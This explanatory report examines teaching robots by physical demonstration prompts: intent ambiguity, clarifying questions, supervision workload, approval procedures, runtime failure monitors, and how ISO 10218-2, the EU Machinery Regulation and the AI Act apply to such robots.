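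Adding words to a demonstration helps only if the robot uses them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites evidence that many robot models respond little to changes in wording, possibly because the detailed camera images override a short instruction. Generalist lists language among GEN-1.5's inputs but has not reported whether an instruction such as "leave the other blocks alone" changes what the robot does after a physical prompt.

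### Showing the goal before acting

A robot can also show what it is about to do. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2026) trained a model to draw its planned path on the camera image before moving. The path has five points, from the gripper's current position to its planned final position. If the robot has to put a tomato into a grey bowl and the line ends at a red box, a person can see the mistake before the gripper gets there.

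The researchers trained the model on 825 demonstrations, always in scenes where several tasks were possible, so that it had to use the demonstration to choose. On six new pick-and-place tasks it scored 60%, with half credit for picking up the object, while a similar model that drew no paths scored 22.5%. On six poking tasks it scored 71.7% and the other model scored 48.3%. Each score comes from 60 attempts. But in simulation, a version that learned to draw paths did better when it did not draw them during the test, perhaps because errors in the paths led to errors in the movements.

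Nobody approved the paths, so these gains came from the drawing itself. Among 20 failed attempts at the tomato task, 40% began with a path to the wrong object or container, as did 45% of those at a poking task. A person who checked the paths might have stopped those attempts. The rest had correct paths but failed in the grasp, the placement or the poke, so checking the goal wouldn't have prevented those failures. A path also doesn't show how hard the robot will press or whether it will go on to sort the other blocks.

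### Asking and correcting

A robot could ask about the rules it cannot tell apart. Two yes-or-no questions are enough for the four rules in the block example. The robot could first ask, "Would you ever want me to move a blue block?" If the answer is yes, the rule is either "any block" or "the block on the left", and the robot can ask whether the block has to be on the left. If the answer is no, it can distinguish the other two rules by asking, "Would another red block do?" In general, k yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules.

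The robot first has to recognise that it is unsure. *CLARA* (2026) found that models without guidance tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Asking users questions brought the results closer to what they wanted, but the researchers have not yet extended the system to real-world robots. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) builds clarifying questions into a robot model so that it resolves an ambiguous instruction before acting.

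A robot can settle some doubts without asking the user. The robot in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) first moves to get a better view, and asks only if the user's intention is still unclear. When a robot does ask, the question should be easy to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that a question that separates the options efficiently may be hard to answer, and that a wrong or unsure answer leads to more questions. Most people could more easily say whether they want the red cup than whether they want the cup with the larger diameter.

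Other misunderstandings become obvious only once the robot moves. Huang and colleagues describe a robot that reached for a pair of scissors before opening the drawer where they belonged. A person told it to open the drawer first, and the system stored the correction for later tasks. To measure whether this helps, they propose repeating the task with and without the stored correction, then trying a new object and drawer.

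A correction can change too much or too little. If an operator tells a robot to put a kit of parts in a different tray, the robot should keep the order and number of parts it has learned. A request to put things down quietly should probably apply from then on, but a correction to one cup's position should not. Corrections also come too late for steps the robot cannot undo, such as dispensing a liquid.

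### The cost in teaching time

None of these studies compares the teaching time of all five remedies, so the table uses invented figures, with 10 seconds for a demonstration, 30 seconds for rearranging the scene, and 12 seconds for each attempt.

| Remedy | Person's time | When the cost recurs |
|---|---|---|
| One contrasting demonstration | 40 seconds | For each ambiguity |
| A spoken instruction | 5 seconds | For each new task |
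| Checking a drawn path | 3 seconds | For each attempt checked |
| Answering two questions | 20 seconds | Whenever the robot is unsure again |
| Watching ten attempts to correct them | 2 minutes, plus the corrections | After each change of task or scene |

An operator would need about five minutes to give three contrasting demonstrations and an instruction, answer two questions, and watch ten attempts, checking the robot's path before each one. That is 30 times as long as the original demonstration, but far less time than recording an hour of data takes. Checking the path before each of 3,000 attempts would take two and a half hours, so the operator would probably do it only for the first few and rely on monitoring after that.

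## Supervising who teaches robots and what they learn

Somebody has to be responsible for checking a robot's planned path or watching its first attempts. With GEN-1's hour of data, specialists could notice a bad habit when they chose the recordings, trained the model or watched the results. With GEN-1.5, a person can record a task and have the robot attempt it within minutes. Generalist suggests that "anyone" could work with a robot this way.

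### What a prompt makes easier and harder to review

A supervisor can watch a ten-second recording in full. If the teacher grips a jar by its loose lid, the supervisor can reject the recording and have a better one a minute later. Deleting the recording also removes the skill. A fine-tuned model is harder to review, because nobody can tell what it learned by inspecting its weights, and reinforcement learning can add behaviour that appears in no recording. Using recordings as prompts also lets the person who knows a job teach it. Someone who packs kits every day can show the robot the right order without first explaining it to an engineer.

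A supervisor who approves a recorded demonstration still doesn't know which intention the model will infer from it, and customers cannot inspect the pretraining that gives the robot most of its skill.

The number of new tasks could be a bigger problem. Suppose a supervisor has 40 hours a week for reviews. If specialists finish two new tasks a week, the supervisor can spend 20 hours on each. If 20 workers each teach one task a day, the supervisor has 100 tasks in a five-day week and 24 minutes for each. That is too short to show that a box-folding robot fails less than 1% of the time, which takes at least an hour.

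Chaining prompts gives the supervisor more to test. A library of 100 prompts allows 9,900 ordered pairs, and a pair can fail in the transition even if both prompts work alone. A new version of the model would also put every earlier approval in doubt, because the supervisor tested the prompts on the old version.

Prompts therefore make a single skill easier to inspect and undo, but they will probably weaken supervision of the workplace as a whole. A company could prevent this by limiting how many new skills it puts into use, or by spending most of its review time on the dangerous ones.

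### How well non-experts teach

Generalist has not published a test in which people without robotics experience recorded prompts for GEN-1.5. Studies of other teaching methods suggest that novices can quickly learn to teach robots, especially with guidance.

*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared three ways of recording demonstrations: moving the robot's arm by hand, controlling it with virtual-reality equipment, and controlling it with a spacemouse, a knob that moves in several directions. The 12 participants were students of computer science or engineering, and half were experts in training robots. They needed less practice to feel confident when they moved the arm by hand. Generalist's handheld grippers also let people make the movement directly, so they may be just as easy to learn to use. But people who feel confident don't necessarily teach well, and factory workers may find the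 equipment harder to use than these students did.

Long tasks require more skill from the teacher. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025), 14 of the 16 participants had never taught a robot by demonstration. Participants could let the robot work up to a chosen point and then demonstrate the rest again, and some went through more than four rounds of correction. One participant left out several of the points that divided the task into parts, and the robot strayed so far from the expected path that the participant abandoned the attempt and asked for a reset.

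A demonstration can complete the task but still teach a robot poorly, for example if the teacher puts a marker into a cup while blocking the camera's view. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) describes a way to train people to avoid such problems. The researchers run robots trained on different styles of demonstration and choose a style based on the results. Augmented-reality cues then guide novices to demonstrate in that style. The researchers test the novices without the cues, immediately and two months later, to see whether they have learned it.

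*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) found that guidance significantly improved novices' demonstrations, even on tasks they had not been trained for, and that the robots' learning improved most on long tasks.

A company could test its own teachers in a similar way, by having each one record prompts for a few standard tasks and counting how often the robot succeeds. Replaying the recorded movement would be a weaker test. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) used replay with eight participants, who typically recorded one demonstration per task and teaching method. Replay suits a robot that repeats a motion, but GEN-1.5 also has to infer the motion's purpose.

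### A procedure for approving a taught task

Factories commonly restrict who can program an industrial robot, test new programs at low speed, and check the installation before production starts. A company could apply the same precautions to prompts. The table uses a robot that unpacks jars as an example.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing teachers | Trained workers record prompts, but only a supervisor can load them for production | Established for robot programs, a proposal for prompts |
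| Keeping a record | The company stores the recording with the teacher's name, the model version, the robot's hand and the workplace | Proposal, with some support in EU law from 2027 |
| Trial | The robot unpacks jars slowly while a person holds a stop switch, or does the task in simulation | Established for robot programs, less informative for learned behaviour |
| Approval | Someone other than the teacher reviews the recording and the test results | Established for whole installations, a proposal for single demonstrations |
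| Limits outside the model | A separate safety controller limits force, speed and area | Established |
| Monitoring | Software warns a person when an attempt is going wrong | Research |
| Withdrawal | Staff stop the robot and delete the prompt wherever it is in use | Emergency stops are established, recalling prompts is a proposal |

Records matter because an approval applies only to the conditions of the test. If a workshop replaces the robot's soft fingers with metal ones, the robot could crack the jars when given the same prompt. If the records show which hand the robot had in each test, staff can find every prompt that needs a new trial.

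An operator learns less from a slow trial of GEN-1.5 than from a slow trial of a programmed robot. If unpacking a jar takes eight seconds at full speed, it takes 32 seconds at quarter speed, so the start of the attempt drops out of the context window before the attempt ends. The trial would still show roughly where the arm goes, but the operator would need full-speed attempts, with everyone out of reach, to measure how often the robot succeeds. Simulated trials have a similar limitation because GEN-1.5 may behave differently in simulation.

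Who approves a new task could depend on how dangerous it is. The teacher might approve a prompt for moving plastic cups inside a fence after ten good attempts, while a specialist would review any task that involves sharp or hot objects or takes place close to people. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, which may be acceptable for plastic cups.

Safety limits enforced outside the model are the best protection against injury. A safety controller measures the arm's speed and position and stops it at the limit, whatever movement the model outputs, so it works even with a prompt that nobody reviewed. The February 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, has clauses on restricted spaces, speed monitoring and force limits where people work beside the robot (ISO, 2025). But these limits don't depend on the task, so an arm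 that stays slow and inside its area can still pack the wrong part or hold a knife with the blade pointing outward.

Deleting a prompt from one robot is easy, but workers may have copied it to other robots or included it in a chain. If someone trained the model on the recording, staff also have to restore the earlier weights. They may then need to inspect whatever the robot made while using the prompt.

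### Detecting failures while the robot works

Researchers are developing monitors that raise an alarm when a learned policy starts to fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel, which checks for two kinds of failure. In the first, the robot behaves erratically because it keeps changing its plan. Sentinel detects this by measuring how much the policy's likely actions shift over time. In the second, the robot moves smoothly without making progress on the task, for example by polishing a jar lid it should be unscrewing. Sentinel uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is progressing.

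*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two signals and adds very little computing. The first works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. The second is better at detecting when the robot keeps retrying the same action or defaults to a movement that doesn't fit the scene. It tends to raise the alarm early but is less accurate. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

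Combining detectors produces more false alarms. If two detectors each independently raise a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts, at least one will do so in almost 10%.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead describes a monitor that reads a set of named features in the activity of the robot's network. These features can help explain an alarm. The researchers evaluate the monitor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random failed attempt a higher alarm score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

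In one test, the monitor scored 0.991, caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A comparison monitor that read the network's full activity caught 95% of failures and had a 6% false alarm rate. On a real robot running the model π0.5, the first monitor's score fell to 0.84 and its false alarm rate was 13%. The 95% interval for that score runs from 0.64 to 1.00, so the monitor's performance on the real robot could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

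Even a low rate of false alarms is a nuisance when a robot is reliable. At 99% success and 300 attempts an hour, a monitor with a 3% false alarm rate would raise about nine false alarms an hour. There would be only three real failures, so three out of four alarms would be false. At 10 seconds each, checking the false alarms would take 1.5 minutes, as long as dealing with the real failures. At a 13% false alarm rate, there would be about 39 an hour, and staff might start to ignore them. With a success rate of 59%, false alarms matter much less because most alarms would be real.

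An early alarm isn't always better either. In two of the simulated test sets, 29% to 38% of the full-activity monitor's alarms came before the simulator registered any failure. Some may have been real early warnings, but others may have been false alarms that happened to come before an unrelated failure.

A correct alarm can be useless if nobody can act on it, or harmful if the robot would have recovered on its own. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by restoring the robot to the same saved state and comparing how different responses affect its progress toward finishing the task. If a jar is slipping, for instance, the comparison could show whether stopping the robot saves time or only interrupts a recovery.

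Tasks taught by a single prompt will probably be harder to monitor. The internal-features monitor was also fitted on as few as six real attempts, but a robot with a new prompt has made none. The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* is for fine-tuned models. A monitor that looks only for signs of trouble could also miss a robot that is smoothly and confidently doing the wrong task. Catching this mistake would require a separate description of what the teacher wanted.

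### How many robots one person can oversee

In the box-folding example, at 99% success, failures take up 1.5 minutes of a person's time per robot each hour. One person could therefore serve at most 40 robots, or about 20 if false alarms take as much time as the failures. At 83% success, the limit is two robots. These are upper limits because they don't allow for rest or for two robots failing at once.

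Measurements of real robots give a rough idea of the workload. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how long one robot worked on each of four tasks and how much help it needed, then estimated the load for a person looking after N robots:

ρ = N × T_int / T_auto

Here T_int is the time a person spent helping, T_auto is the time the robot worked, and ρ is the share of the person's time that the robots take up. On the test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten robots would take up about 31% of one person's time. For the other three tasks, the share was between 8.5% and 24%.

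This estimate doesn't come from running ten robots, and an average doesn't show how often robots would have to wait for help. If each of ten robots independently needed help 3% of the time, two or more would need it at once between 3% and 4% of the time. But a shared cause, such as a delivery of badly printed boxes, could make them all fail at once.

*HELP* (2026) describes a real setup in which two people supervised 12 robots during training. A floor operator walked around, reset the scenes and could press a key on a portable keyboard to request help for a robot. A predictive model also flagged robots in trouble. The second person, the teleoperator, then received that robot's camera images in a headset and took control. This split let the teleoperator concentrate on difficult movements, such as slowing down to insert a test tube, instead of walking between robots.

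One person can nominally supervise many more machines than that, but evidently without having time to look after each one. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies for the US military research agency DARPA showed that one person could supervise 100 air and ground robots, but their workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload.

Robots could also learn from each other and so need fewer human corrections. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pooled their attempts to improve one shared policy, and success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. This would greatly reduce the work of dealing with failures. But the policy changes after it is first approved, and a bad update could reach all 96 robots. A supervisor would therefore need to test each update, ideally on a few robots, before it spreads to the rest.

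### Robot applications under ISO 10218

ISO 10218-2 focuses on the robot application, which includes the robot system, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* adds the robot's defined intended use to that list. A robot arm that moves from packing paper tissues to packing hot metal bolts is part of a different application, even if the arm is unchanged, because the workpieces are different. ISO uses almost the same two loads to explain why similar applications can carry different risks.

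It is less clear whether a new demonstration changes the application when the objects stay the same. A physical prompt sets the robot's task, much as a task program does, so any new prompt could be read as changing part of the application. But a second, clearer recording of the same jar task hardly seems to create a new application, and the definition doesn't specify how large a change has to be. The practical test is whether the new prompt could make the robot do anything the existing risk assessment doesn't cover.

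The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public, including factories, warehouses and laboratories. It excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a robot that a family teaches at home.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The old directive gave little guidance on which changes to a machine require a new safety assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The Regulation calls such a change a substantial modification, and all of these conditions have to hold:

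- The change comes after the machine is on the market or in use, and it can be physical or digital.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification at work takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including assessing it and declaring, on their sole responsibility, that it meets the rules. Private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

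The table applies both sets of rules to a robot that has been unpacking jars.

| New demonstration | New application under ISO 10218-2? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer recording of the same task | Probably not | No, if the risks stay the same |
| Unpacking knives behind the existing fence | Yes, the workpieces are different | No, if the fence already gives enough protection |
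| Unpacking knives at an open bench, which requires a light curtain and changes to the safety controls | Yes | Yes, unless the manufacturer planned for it |
| Lifting loads so heavy that the robot needs a stronger base | Yes | Yes, unless the manufacturer planned for it |

Most new demonstrations would therefore not be substantial modifications, even when they create a new application that needs its own risk assessment. Whether a demonstration legally counts as one depends on what the robot might do and what protection that requires, not on how long the teaching took.

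The condition about the manufacturer's plans is the hardest to apply. A company that advertises a robot as teachable by anyone has, in a sense, foreseen every demonstration. If such general foresight is enough, customers will hardly ever make a substantial modification, but the manufacturer's risk assessment would have to cover an almost unlimited range of tasks. If the manufacturer has to foresee each task, a worker who uses handheld grippers to teach the robot an unforeseen one could make the employer legally responsible as a manufacturer. The Regulation's definition doesn't settle which reading is correct. A manufacturer could reduce the uncertainty by stating a range of permitted tasks, such as moving blunt objects under two kilograms within a marked area.

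The Regulation requires something similar for machines with some autonomy and "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must keep them from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". But Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. When an operator loads a prompt, GEN-1.5's behaviour changes but its weights stay fixed, which suggests that the model isn't evolving. Ten gradient steps change the weights as well. Regulators could reasonably decide either way on whether GEN-1.5 counts as self-evolving.

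Machines must collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration, and it is similarly unclear whether loading a demonstration counts as one. The control system must also prevent operators from changing settings or rules, including while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard. If a demonstration counts as a setting or rule, the machine itself would have to reject dangerous demonstrations, which would require much more than a drag-and-drop interface.

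The Regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce operators' stress and fatigue as far as possible, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A robot that is safe only if someone watches it constantly would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Official guidance is still incomplete. The Commission's guide to the Regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, and IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, lists draft chapters dated 18 October. Companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) show that in April the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing such standards under the Regulation.

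### The EU AI Act

The AI Act would have imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved most of this into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. A company that installs a robot in early 2027 may therefore have to follow the new machinery rules before the AI requirements are ready.

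Those requirements may not apply to a model that only moves objects. Under the AI Act, AI inside a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an assessment by an outside body. According to the Omnibus, AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and automation alone doesn't count. Unpacking jars doesn't serve that purpose, but deciding when to stop for a person does.

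However, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the exemption as covering AI whose failure poses no risk to health or safety. A model that controls a robot holding a knife could injure someone if it failed, even if it was not built for a safety purpose.

Separate safety controls would probably keep many such robots out of the high-risk category. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. If a conventional controller enforces the limits on force, speed and area, the learned model doesn't perform those safety functions. The manufacturer can then usually do its own assessment, unless the machine belongs to another listed category. The manufacturer still has to include the robot's learned behaviour in the risk assessment.
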